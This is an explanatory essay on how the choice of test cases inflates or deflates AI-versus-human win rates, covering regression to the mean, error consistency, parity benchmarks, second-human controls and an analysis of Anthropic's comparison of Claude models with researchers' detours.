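# Selection effects in comparisons of AI choices with human decisions

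## How test cases are chosen when AI is compared with people

To test whether an AI system makes better decisions than people, researchers often give it situations in which people have already made a decision, then count how often the AI's choice was better. Such studies exist for medical diagnosis, chess, forecasting and the day-to-day direction of AI research. Their results depend on how good the AI and the people are, but also on how the researchers picked the situations. The part of a result that comes from how the situations were picked is called a selection effect.

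Suppose a hospital searches its records and pulls out 20 files in which its doctors made the wrong diagnosis. It gives these files to an AI system, with exactly the information the doctors had at the time. The AI gets 16 of the 20 right. Does this show that it is better at diagnosis than the doctors?

These figures don't show whether the AI diagnoses better than the doctors. The 20 files were chosen because the doctors' diagnoses were wrong, so the doctors were bound to score zero. The hospital has thousands of other files, presumably most of them with correct diagnoses, and the AI might get a tenth of those wrong, or hardly any. If all 20 patients had a cancer that the doctors missed, a program that answered "cancer" to every file would score 20 out of 20. The test shows that the AI can find the right answer in many files where a doctor did not, but it doesn't show how many of those answers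 a second doctor would have found when reading the same files for the first time.

### The parts of a comparison

A comparison starts from a pool of decisions, such as the treatment decisions for all the patients a hospital saw in a year. A rule determines which of them become test cases. A test case is a decision that both the AI and a human face, or that the AI faces after a human has made it. For each test case, either a judge compares the AI's choice with the human's, or the outcome shows which was better. The win rate is the share of test cases in which the AI's choice comes out better than the human's.

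*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on office work, has all of these parts. The researchers recruited experienced professionals from 44 occupations, who turned pieces of their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, often some reference files, and the product that the professional delivered. The AI gets the same request and files. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the occupation then rank the unlabelled products and justify the ranking, which takes over an hour per comparison on average. One difference from the hospital's 20 files is that the procedure does not select for work that the professional had done badly.

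The AI's win rate also depends on how ties are counted. Suppose a judge looks at 20 pairs and finds 8 wins for the AI, 6 ties and 6 losses. The win rate is 40% if ties count as failures, 55% if each counts as half a win, and 70% if they count as successes. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, counts ties as successes and calls the result the "win-tie rate". An output that ties with the expert's receives full credit for its value. This method is misleading when every test case is a known human mistake. In the hospital's test, every diagnosis is either right or wrong and the doctor's is always wrong, so the AI cannot lose, and the four files it missed count as ties. Its win rate is 80%, but its win-tie rate is 100%, and a program that guesses would also have a win-tie rate of 100%.

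The human choice can be the decision someone made at the time, perhaps while patients were waiting, or a new one made for the study. A matched baseline is a human comparison that uses the same cases, information, tools and selection rule as the AI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI against human mental abilities, recommends that people do the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools, which covers most of this definition. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, makes the more modest recommendation that developers disclose what resources the human participants had and where the human test differed from the AI's.

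The hospital's test was skewed even though its doctors and its AI saw the same files, because only the doctors' answers decided which files were included. The remedy is a second-human control, a matched baseline in which a new person decides the same case without seeing the first person's choice or its result. Like the AI, the new doctor comes fresh to a case that somebody else got wrong. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US FDA's guidance on software that marks suspicious spots in radiology images, includes a similar idea. It lists a second clinician as one possible control if the software is to serve as a second reader. Some researchers also collect fresh human readings alongside the AI's. For *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, a study of tubes and catheters on chest X-rays, two radiologists re-read a subset of the images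 that the language models had read, without seeing the reference answers, the models' outputs or each other's assessments.

Each test case also needs a standard for judging which choice was correct. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a methods paper on the quality of decisions, distinguishes between having people judge each case and relying on what happened afterwards. Case-by-case judgments are often impractical to obtain, and outcomes reflect luck as well as skill. For example, a doctor who sends home a patient with a one-in-a-thousand risk of a blood clot may have decided well even if the patient turns out to have one.

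Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. A judge who has read how a case ended will find the doctor's mistake more obvious than it was. In blind adjudication, judges compare two choices without knowing which came from the AI and, in the stricter form, without knowing how the case ended. Even hiding the source is hard. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but left style and content unchanged, and they acknowledge that experts may have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

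Sometimes the outcome needed to judge whether the AI or the person chose better does not exist. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the repayment records showed who was right. But there was no record when the officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, because the loan was never made. Statisticians call such data selective labels because they contain an outcome only for the option that the human chose. The outcome that would have followed the other choice is called the counterfactual outcome. A researcher who drops the cases without a record is selecting test cases based on the human's decisions, perhaps without noticing.

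### Five rules for picking the cases

The same hospital could have filled its test in at least five ways.

- Because the human erred: it takes files from its register of missed diagnoses.
- Because the case is hard: it takes patients with two diseases whose symptoms overlap, whatever the doctor concluded.
- Because AI and human disagree: it runs the AI over last year's files and pulls those in which the two diagnoses differ.
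- Because AI failed: it keeps only files that an AI system has already got wrong.
- At random from all decisions: it draws 200 of last year's files by lot.

Selection on human error means choosing test cases because the human's decision in them is known or thought to have been poor. One problem is that people's errors are partly bad luck. For example, a doctor who was tired, or who heard about the key symptom late in the conversation, might well get the same case right next week. Regression to the mean is the tendency of a new attempt to be closer to average than one picked for being unusually bad or good. The AI's answer is a new attempt, but it is compared with a human attempt picked for being bad, which favors the AI.

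Psychologists have made the same mistake. *Regressive research* concerns experiments on unconscious perception in which researchers test everybody's awareness, keep only the participants who scored as "unaware", and measure their performance on another task. If the awareness test were no better than a coin toss, the "unaware" group would be a random sample of the participants. They would perform about as well as everyone else, and this would look like proof of unconscious ability.

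Selecting hard cases differs from selecting on human error as long as the difficulty shows in the case itself, because neither side's answers then decide which cases are included. The FDA calls a study with many hard cases a stress test, and its example is a set with many small polyps for software that looks for polyps of all sizes. The result can still mislead, because software that helps most with difficult images will look more useful in a stress test than in ordinary use. If a hospital calls a file hard because its doctors got it wrong, it is again selecting on human error.

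Disagreement sampling means examining mainly or only the cases in which the AI and the human chose differently. This saves a great deal of work. Cases where both gave the same diagnosis cannot show which is more accurate, because both were right or both were wrong. But examining only disagreements cannot show how often both were wrong. A long-known version of this method in laboratory medicine is discrepancy analysis, in which only the samples where two tests disagree get a further test. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that methodologists typically advise against it because it yields biased estimates of accuracy. The further test can also be wrong. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, the investigators retested only the discordant samples and declined to treat the retest as showing which result had been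 correct.

A study can review a larger share of disagreements than agreements and still estimate results for the whole pool if it uses sampling weights. A sampling weight is the number of cases in the full pool that one reviewed case represents. For example, if the AI and the doctors disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 files, specialists might review 100 disagreements and 100 agreements, each chosen at random. Each reviewed disagreement would then represent 10 files, and each reviewed agreement would represent 90.

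People who build tests for language models often pick cases because AI failed on them, since a test that every model passes is of little use to them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) accepted a question that called for an exact answer only if every model the organisers tried got it wrong. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026), a collection of research-level mathematics questions, used a looser rule and accepted a question if at most three of five models solved it. This is the reverse of the hospital's mistake. It lowers the scores of the models used for screening, and would give a mathematician who then sat the same questions an unfair advantage over them. The FDA advises against choosing test cases based on the software's own performance.

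Choosing cases at random favours neither the AI nor the people, and taking every case in order of arrival comes close to this. *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms* used both methods, with the first 1,000 consecutive eligible chest X-rays from each of three parts of Glasgow's health service and another 1,000 drawn at random from an earlier year. But serious errors and rare diseases are scarce among ordinary patients, so a random sample has to be large to contain enough of them, and someone has to establish the right answer for every case, including the uneventful ones.

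### Three questions a win rate may answer

Whether a rule for choosing test cases does harm depends on what the researcher wants to know. Medical reviewers who use QUADAS-3, a tool for appraising studies of diagnostic tests hosted by the University of Bristol, therefore describe the ideal trial for their question before they grade any real study. They look for bias in four areas, including the choice of participants. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues, 2026) lists model against clinician, assisted against unassisted reading, and model against model as separate kinds of comparison. These correspond roughly to three things people want to learn from a win rate.

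Most readers of a headline want to know whether the AI is better than people overall. That depends on the whole pool of files, including the easy ones and the doctors' successes in their true proportions. The hospital's test used only files the doctors got wrong, so its 80% would be the same whether the AI was excellent or dreadful on all the others. Judging the 20 files more carefully would not fix this. Testing 200 missed diagnoses instead would only measure the AI's performance on missed diagnoses more precisely.

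A hospital manager may have a narrower question, whether the AI could catch errors that the hospital's doctors make. The 20 files of known mistakes are suitable for testing this, and the AI's 16 out of 20 is useful evidence, but only part of the answer. On a working day nobody knows which diagnoses are mistaken, so the AI has to comment on all of them, and each time it objects to a sound diagnosis, a doctor loses time or a patient has an unnecessary scan. An AI that catches 16 errors is probably worth having if it also raises 30 false alarms, but probably not if it raises 3,000. The number of false alarms can't be measured from the 20 files because they contain no sound diagnoses. Finding out whether a doctor would give way when the AI was right also takes a study of doctors working with the AI.

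Developers often want to know whether a new model is better than the last one. For that purpose, selecting cases that people got wrong may not matter. Both models face the same 20 files and the same wrong diagnoses, so if the older model got 9 right and the newer one 16, the doctors' score of zero doesn't affect the comparison. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares successive models in this way, using moments at which a researcher took a wrong turn, while acknowledging that model against researcher "isn't a like-for-like comparison". Such a test measures progress only on the kind of case that people get wrong, and passing 50% has no special meaning, since that isn't the point at which a model overtakes people in general. The older model must also have played no part in the original decisions. If the doctors had been relying on it when they went wrong, the 20 files would partly be a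 collection of its own mistakes, and the newer model would look better than it is. Tests built from AI failures always have this flaw when a model used to select the cases is compared with a later one.

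## Why choosing human mistakes raises the AI's win rate

The hospital's AI found the right diagnosis in 16 of the 20 files that its doctors had got wrong, but an AI no better than those doctors could have had the same score. The parity benchmark is the win rate that an AI exactly as good as the people would get on the cases a study has selected. It depends on how the researchers picked the cases, and it is easy to calculate in simple situations.

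### Right-or-wrong answers

Suppose the AI and the doctors are each right 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a file that the doctor got wrong is no more likely than any other to trip up the AI. On 100 ordinary files, the average result would be this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 64 | 16 |
| Doctor wrong | 16 | 4 |

The AI wins 16 files, loses 16 and ties 68, as one would expect from two equally accurate diagnosticians. Suppose the hospital keeps only the bottom row. The AI wins 16 of those 20 files, ties the other 4 and loses none, because all 16 of its losses were in the top row. Its win rate rises from 16% to 80% if ties count as failures, or from 50% to 90% if each tie counts as half a win.

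A much worse AI would also look good if it were judged only on the doctors' 20 mistakes. If it were right 60% of the time, it would lose 32 of the 100 files and win 12. All 12 wins would be among those 20 mistakes, so its win rate on them would be 60%, with no losses.

If the hospital instead picked the 20 files that the first AI got wrong, the doctors would win 16 and lose none. Real data show the effect in both directions. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' lists of possible diagnoses for 2,133 written medical cases with those of five language models, all now long out of date. Individual physicians left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those, depending on the model. The models left it off in 34% to 54% of cases, and individual physicians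 listed it in 30% to 38% of those. A reader who saw only one group's misses would think that the other group was rescuing it.

### When both sides make the same mistakes

AI and human errors are usually not independent. The models in that study listed the correct diagnosis in 46% to 66% of all cases, but in only 31% to 51% of the cases that a physician had missed. If the errors had been independent, the two ranges would have been the same.

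Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of this overlap called error consistency, written κ (kappa), for comparing people with image-recognition software. It starts from the share of cases in which the two sides are both right or both wrong, and asks how far that share exceeds what independent errors would produce:

κ = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

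In the table above, both shares are 68%, so κ is 0. If the AI and the doctors made mistakes on exactly the same files, κ would be 1.

For two equally accurate sides, κ has a simple meaning. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, imagine that one side copies the other's result in some fraction of cases and answers independently in the rest, and they prove that κ equals the copied fraction. This gives the correction to the 16. On a file that the doctor got wrong, the AI repeats the failure with probability κ. Otherwise it answers afresh and is right 80% of the time. So on the 20 mistakes it can expect

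20 × 0.8 × (1 − κ) = 16 × (1 − κ) wins.

That is 12 wins if κ is 0.25, 8 if κ is 0.5, and none if κ is 1. The AI's overall accuracy is 80% in every case. With κ at 0.25, the AI and the doctors would each win 12 of the 100 ordinary files and tie on 76. κ can also be negative. At −0.25, the AI would be right on all 20 of the doctors' mistakes and would make all its own mistakes on other files.

So an AI exactly as accurate as the doctors could score anything from 0 to 20 on this test. The 20 files can't be used to predict the score, because the doctors were wrong in all of them and, as Klein and colleagues point out, κ is zero when one side is always wrong, whatever the other side does. Even on ordinary cases κ is hard to estimate. In their simulations, 400 cases still left a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide. The figures from Zöller and colleagues give a κ of roughly 0.3, but their physicians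 and models were not equally accurate, so the formula for the 16 doesn't apply directly.

### Decisions that are better or worse by degrees

Many decisions, such as treatment plans and chess moves, can be excellent, decent or poor rather than simply right or wrong. Suppose that the quality of the AI's decision and the quality of the human's are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that a researcher keeps only the cases in which the human's draw was in the lowest fraction q of that distribution. How often does the AI make the better decision in those cases?

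A fraction 1 − q of the AI's draws lie above the cutoff, and these beat every human decision that the researcher kept. The other draws, a fraction q, lie below the cutoff. There the AI and the human are both drawing from the same bottom slice, so each wins half the time. The AI's win rate is therefore

(1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2.

If the researcher keeps only the worse half of the human decisions, an equally good AI wins 75% of the cases. It wins 87.5% if only the worst quarter is kept, and 95% if only the worst tenth is. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter, because the calculation uses only the ranking of the draws. Ties don't arise if quality is fine-grained enough.

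If a researcher instead keeps only the human's best decisions, the AI's win rate falls. When these are the top fraction r, the AI can win only if its own choice is also in the top fraction r, which happens with probability r, and it wins half of those cases. Its win rate is therefore r/2, or 12.5% against the human's best quarter. The same AI and the same people can produce a win rate of 87.5% or 12.5%, depending on whether the researcher keeps the worst or the best quarter of the human decisions.

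AI researchers know the mirror image of this effect, from comparisons between models, as the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examines language model leaderboards and finds that ranking models by score selects favourable noise along with ability, even if every model takes the test once, on questions it has never seen. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers systems that keep whichever proposed change measures best. In one of its examples, a change makes the system worse by an amount e, and the measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of e. If the system accepts the change only when the measured effect is positive, the accepted measurements overstate the true effect by about 1.53e on average, so the harmful change looks like an improvement of about half of e. A study that tries several AI models on a set of human mistakes and reports the best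 one combines this bias with the bias from selecting mistakes.

### When researchers pick the mistakes imperfectly

The 1 − q/2 formula assumes the researcher knows exactly how good each human decision was. In practice, researchers rely on a signal, such as a bad outcome, a complaint or a reviewer's impression, and the signal is sometimes wrong.

How much inflation remains depends on the correlation ρ (rho) between the signal and the true quality of the human's decision. The signal is worthless when ρ is 0 and ranks the decisions perfectly when ρ is 1. The derivation below assumes that the AI's quality A, the human's quality H and the signal S all follow normal distributions (bell curves) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It also assumes that A is independent of H and S, and that the researcher keeps every case in which S is below its median.

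- The AI wins when its margin, A − H, is above zero. The researcher keeps the case when −S is above zero. So the question is how often both are above zero together.
- The margin is the difference of two independent draws, so its standard deviation is √2. Its covariance with −S is ρ, since only the H part is related to the signal. The correlation between the margin and −S is therefore ρ/√2.
- A classical result gives the probability that two such quantities with correlation x are both above zero: 1/4 + arcsin(x)/(2π), where arcsin is the inverse sine in radians. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, note that it usually goes by the name of Sheppard's theorem, although Stieltjes proposed it earlier.
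- The researcher keeps half of all cases, so the win rate among them is twice this probability.

The parity benchmark is thus

1/2 + arcsin(ρ/√2)/π.

With a perfect signal, this gives a win rate of 75%, the same as 1 − q/2 for the worse half. The win rate is 64% when ρ is 0.6 and 61.5% when ρ is 0.5. A stricter cutoff raises the win rate. If the researcher keeps only the worst-looking tenth of decisions, an equally good AI wins about 74% of them when ρ is 0.5.

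An AI that beats people in 60% of the decisions they seemed to get wrong may therefore be no better than they are, or even slightly worse. A baseline of 50% is wrong for this win rate. The correct baseline has to be measured, because ρ depends on the true quality of the decisions, which the researcher was already unsure about.

### Regression to the mean

Francis Galton described the statistical effect behind these calculations in the 19th century. *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* reports that large seeds produced offspring smaller than themselves, while very small seeds produced larger ones. Galton also offered prizes for family records and obtained the heights of 930 adult children and their parents. The average height was 68¼ inches, with women's heights converted to the men's scale. Children were on average only two-thirds as far from that figure as the average of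 their two parents. For example, when the parents' average was 3 inches above it, their children averaged about 2 inches above it.

Galton compared this to adding a fixed proportion of water to wine. In his account, a child inherits partly from its parents and partly from more distant ancestors, who are about average as a group, so any exceptional trait is diluted. He also saw that the law applied to the transmission of "badness as of goodness", which is why it matters for a collection of human mistakes.

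Galton also found regression to the mean when he started from the children. The parents of a man of unusual height were on average only a third as far from the mean height as he was. Children can't have influenced the height their parents grew to, so the effect doesn't require a force that pulls families towards the average. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) explain in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that it occurs whenever two paired measurements are not perfectly correlated. A student with an extremely high mark in a midterm exam will tend to have a less extreme mark in the final, even without becoming less able. The first mark probably included some good luck, and there is no reason to expect the same luck twice. When the second measurement is independent of the first, as with the AI's draws, it goes all the way back to the mean on average.

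The effect in the exam example, where the same student sits both tests, also occurs when a doctor and an AI diagnose the same cases. According to *Some examples of regression towards the mean* (Bland and Altman, 1994), it occurs whenever one selects an extreme group on one variable and then measures another variable for that group, and it is larger when the correlation is weaker. Here the first variable can be the quality of the doctor's decision and the second the quality of the AI's. If the two are equally good overall and the correlation between them is c, then when the doctor's decision is 2 standard deviations below average, the AI's will on average be 2c standard deviations below. If c is 0.5, the AI's decisions in these cases will on average be 1 standard deviation better than the doctor's, even though the AI is no better overall.

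*Regression to the mean* (2005), a guide for epidemiologists, adds that the effect is more noticeable when measurement error is greater and when researchers follow up only a subsample chosen by its first measurement. A collection of known mistakes is such a subsample.

Having a lot of data doesn't prevent this error. Kelly and Price (2005) recall Secrist, who concluded from business data in his 1933 book *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business* that all companies were converging towards mediocrity. The statistician Harold Hotelling pointed out that this result followed from simple mathematics. In a later letter, Hotelling (1934) compared the exercise to "proving the multiplication table by arranging elephants in rows and columns".

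### Bad luck, hard cases and real weaknesses

How much of the AI's score on human mistakes comes from regression to the mean depends on why the people went wrong.

Some cases are hard for everybody. If an X-ray is too blurred to show a fracture, the doctor misses it and the AI presumably does too. Such a case doesn't inflate the AI's win rate, even though it is in the test because of a human error. There seem to be plenty of these cases. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison on 150 primary care cases. All five AI systems gave the wrong leading diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those, every physician who responded was also wrong.

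Shared difficulty can go into the formula for imperfect selection. Let c be the share of the variation in quality that comes from the difficulty of the case, which both sides face, while the rest is each side's own. The difficulty drops out when one subtracts the human's quality from the AI's, and the parity benchmark becomes

1/2 + arcsin(ρ × √((1 − c)/2))/π.

| ρ, how well the signal tracks the human's quality | Parity benchmark, no shared difficulty (c = 0) | Parity benchmark, half shared (c = 0.5) |
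|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 61.5% | 58% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 63% |
| 1 | 75% | 67% |

If difficulty explained everything (c = 1), the benchmark would be 50% however the researcher chose the cases.

Other errors are one person's bad luck, such as a tired doctor's slip, and this is where the inflation comes from.

People make other errors regularly. For example, doctors might tend to mistake a certain rare disease for a common one. If the AI recognises the rare disease, it has a real advantage that would show up again in a test on next year's patients with the disease, whereas an advantage that arose because a doctor was tired would not.

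One way to reduce the role of luck is to select cases that several people independently got wrong, instead of cases that one person got wrong. In Zöller and colleagues' data, individual physicians' lists lacked the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, while the pooled lists of five physicians lacked it in 22%. The models found the diagnosis in 31% to 51% of the cases that an individual missed, but in only 17% to 32% of the cases that all five physicians missed. Presumably many of the individual misses were slips that colleagues would have corrected, and the cases that remained were hard for the models too.

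### Measuring the benchmark with a second human

A win rate on known mistakes doesn't separate luck from a real advantage, but a second-human control does.

Suppose 10 of the hospital's 20 files were slips, which a new doctor would get right nine times out of ten. The other 10 came from patients with the rare disease, which doctors recognise one time in ten. New doctors who read all 20 files would get about 10 right, 9 of the slips and 1 of the others. If the AI gets 16 right, it has a real advantage of 6 files. But if all 20 files had been slips, new doctors would have got about 18 right, 2 more than the AI. The hospital's original test gives the AI 16 out of 20 in both cases.

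Drug trials use a placebo group for much the same reason. *Regression towards the mean* (Bland, 2004) gives the example of a trial of borage oil for eczema. Patients tend to join such a trial when their symptoms are bad, and those who received the placebo improved too. Without the placebo group, researchers would have credited the oil with the improvement. The new doctors' score is the equivalent of the placebo group's improvement.

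For decisions of varying quality, a researcher can use the second human in two ways. One is to compare both the AI and the second human with the original decision. The second human's win rate then directly estimates the parity benchmark, so the researcher doesn't need to know ρ or c. The other is to compare the AI's choice with the second human's. Neither choice was selected for being bad, so an AI with the same strengths and weaknesses as people should win half the time, counting each tie as half a win.

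That condition about strengths and weaknesses matters because people tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Geirhos and colleagues found that human observers agreed well beyond chance on which images were hard to classify. The image-recognition networks of the time agreed with each other even more, but in two of three experiments their agreement with humans was close to zero. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, found a similar overlap among people. Participants working without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Majority votes raised this to 70.5%, less than the 75.6% expected if their errors had been independent.

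So a second doctor will repeat some of the first one's mistakes, and an AI may repeat fewer. Suppose κ is 0.5 between two doctors and 0.1 between a doctor and the AI, and everyone is right 80% of the time overall. The formula 16 × (1 − κ) then shows that the second doctor gets 8 of the 20 files right and the AI gets about 14. The AI really is better on the files that the first doctor got wrong, but it is no better overall, because it makes more errors than the second doctor on the other files. A second-human control removes the luck from the comparison, but the cases are still ones on which people do badly.

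Using a second AI model instead of a person might save a researcher money. The model may indicate how another AI would have done, but it is a poor guide to how another person would have done. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer.

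The AI, like the new person, must not see the first answer. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites an analysis of 58 cases from a trial in which a language model worked alongside clinicians. The model reproduced all of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it answered first and in 48% when it answered second. A second doctor who saw the first diagnosis might well do the same, which would make the measured benchmark too low.

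The benchmark could also be too high, because a doctor who knows that every file contains a mistake will look harder than usual and distrust the obvious diagnosis. Mixing in files with correct diagnoses prevents this. If the original doctor had ten minutes and the new one has an hour, part of the improvement comes from the extra time, which is appropriate only if the AI also worked without time pressure. Twenty files is also a very small sample, since a single diagnosis moves the benchmark by 5 percentage points.

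### From the mistakes back to all decisions

To learn whether the AI is better overall, one also needs its results on the decisions that people made well. Let s be the share of weak human decisions in the whole pool. Then

overall win rate = s × (win rate on weak human decisions) + (1 − s) × (win rate on strong human decisions).

The arithmetic is the same as with sampling weights. It holds exactly as long as the researcher separates weak from strong human decisions by the same rule throughout and the tested cases are representative of their group. It also holds when the signal used to separate them is unreliable, because "weak" then means "looked weak".

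The earlier examples fit the formula. In the right-or-wrong case, s is 20% and the AI wins 80% of the weak decisions. It wins none of the strong ones, because it can at best tie with a correct diagnosis. With ties counted as failures, the overall win rate is 0.2 × 80% = 16%. In the graded case with the worst quarter, an equally good AI wins 87.5% of the weak decisions and 37.5% of the strong ones, which is r/2 with r = 3/4. The overall win rate is 0.25 × 87.5% + 0.75 × 37.5% = 50%.

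Amoei and colleagues propose that, before adopting an AI system, hospitals record all four combinations of right and wrong answers from the clinician and the model. They illustrate this with invented figures for 1,000 cases. The clinician alone is wrong in 80 cases, the model alone in 60, and both in 15. Among the clinician's 95 errors, the model wins 80, or 84%. Over all 1,000 cases, it wins 8%, loses 6% and ties the rest. The model is more accurate than the clinician, but by much less than a reader would guess from the 84%. The 15 shared errors are also about twice the 7 that independent errors would produce, so in this example the model is a less reliable check on the clinician than one would expect from its accuracy alone.

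When a study covers only human mistakes, the AI's overall win rate could be almost anything. Suppose that a tenth of human decisions are weak and the AI wins 90% of those. Its overall win rate could then range from 9%, if it lost every other case, to 99%, if it won them all. To reach 50%, it would have to win about 46% of the other cases. If the quality of human and AI decisions were drawn independently and the study picked out exactly the weakest tenth of human decisions, an AI as good as people would win 95% of the weak cases and 45% of the others. The AI that wins 90% of the weak cases therefore does slightly worse on them than an AI that is only as good as people.

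## Research sessions where the human took a wrong turn

The hospital's 20 files are invented, but Anthropic has run a similar test on its own researchers. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by the company's in-house Anthropic Institute, argues that AI is already speeding up AI development. Most of the evidence concerns work with a clear goal, such as fixing a bug or making a program run faster, but one test examined judgment by checking whether a Claude model could choose a better next step in an open-ended investigation than the researcher had chosen.

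### How the test worked

Anthropic took its cases from real sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, between January and March 2026. In these sessions, a researcher and a Claude model worked on a problem with no set method, such as finding the cause of repeated crashes in a training run or of a model's weak benchmark results. Anthropic looked for detours, where the researcher led the session off course before it got back on track, and used 129 of them in the test.

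Anthropic gave various Claude models only the work from before each wrong turn and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. Anthropic doesn't say whether the judge could declare a tie. If it could, and 10% of the comparisons were ties that counted as failures, counting each tie as half a win would raise Mythos Preview's win rate to 69%.

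Anthropic acknowledges that this comparison selects on human error. It says that it deliberately picked moments where the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so the result is not a like-for-like comparison of model and human judgment. Unlike the hospital's AI, a model can do worse than the human here, because a detour may have been reasonable to try and the model may propose something worse. Even at moments when the researcher was about to go wrong, Opus 4.5 failed to beat the researcher's choice about half the time.

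The test also includes only sessions that got back on track, so it leaves out investigations that never recovered. This may be reasonable, because a judge can assess a next step more easily when the session shows what eventually worked. But the missing sessions are probably harder, and they are where better advice would have been most useful.

The model also gets its question exactly when the decision matters. A researcher makes many small decisions in a session and doesn't know which will waste an afternoon. The researcher may know things that aren't in the session, though, such as what a colleague tried last week. That helps the researcher choose, but it can make a sensible choice look odd to a judge who reads only the session.

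### What a score of 64% could mean

With 129 moments, luck in which sessions ended up in the test makes a noticeable difference. A rough 95% confidence interval for a share p measured on n cases is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The intervals are 42% to 60% for Opus 4.5 and 56% to 72% for Mythos Preview. They would be wider if a few researchers contributed many of the detours. The intervals also don't account for how Anthropic picked the moments.

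Mythos Preview's 64% should be compared with the parity benchmark, the win rate of an AI exactly as good as the researchers. By the formula for imperfect selection, the benchmark is also 64% if Anthropic in effect kept the worse-looking half of its researchers' decisions, using a signal that has a correlation of 0.6 with their true quality. If it kept only the worst-looking tenth, the benchmark is about 74% even with a correlation of 0.5. In either case, Mythos Preview would be no better than a second researcher. The benchmark is lower if the moments were hard for everyone, and Anthropic does describe them as challenging situations in which the right step isn't obvious. We can't tell from the published figures which of these cases is closest to the truth.

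Anthropic's chart of the results also has a line called the practical ceiling, which marks the score of an "ideal" answer written by a model that could see the whole session, including the ending. Even this answer can lose, because the judge makes mistakes and because some detours were sensible choices that happened to lead nowhere. That makes the ceiling a more realistic upper limit than 100%. If the ceiling were 80%, a model that scored 64% would have reached four-fifths of the ideal answer's score. But the model that wrote the ideal answer knew things that neither the researcher nor the tested models could have known at the time, so the ceiling doesn't show how well a good researcher could have done.

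A second-human control would show that. Other Anthropic researchers could read the same 129 unfinished sessions and propose a next step, and the same judge could compare their proposals with the original choices. If each session took half an hour to read, this would take about 65 hours. If their proposals beat the original choices 50% of the time, Mythos Preview's 64% would be a real advantage on this kind of moment, but if they did so 70% of the time, the model would be behind.

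Elsewhere in the same article, Anthropic does report human and AI results on the same task. It gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic points out that these speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, but nobody chose the code on the grounds that a person had failed to improve it.

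### The moments when the researcher chose well

In a footnote, Anthropic describes checking the judge by running the same test on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time at these moments. With 127 moments, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 13% to 27%.

This rules out a judge that always favours the AI, and it also limits how strong a milder bias could be. Suppose the judge sides with the AI in some fixed share of cases, regardless of merit. The AI would win at least that share of the strong moments, so the share can't be much above 20%. In the worst case, where this bias explains all of the AI's wins at strong moments, Mythos Preview would have won 55% of the detours that the judge decided on merit, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.64, its overall win rate on the detours.

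The check would not detect hindsight bias. The judge had access to each session's outcome, so it may have marked the researcher down for a detour because the detour failed. The same judge would mark a researcher up for a strong move because the move worked. This bias would raise the AI's score on the detours and lower it at the strong moments, which is also what we would expect from a fair judge.

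A judge with a severe form of this bias could produce Anthropic's figures. Suppose the judge considers only how the researcher's step turned out in 44% of cases. In the other 56%, it weighs the two proposals properly and prefers the AI's 36% of the time, at both detours and strong moments. The AI then wins 64% of the detours (44% + 0.56 × 36%) and 20% of the strong moments (0.56 × 36%). Yet when the judge weighs the proposals properly, the AI loses nearly two-thirds of the time, even at the detours. There is no evidence that the judge was this biased, but the check couldn't have revealed such a bias.

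This design would make it difficult to hide which proposal was the researcher's, because a judge who reads the rest of the session can see what the researcher did. A judge who stopped reading at the same point as the tested models wouldn't see this, but would also know less about which step was right.

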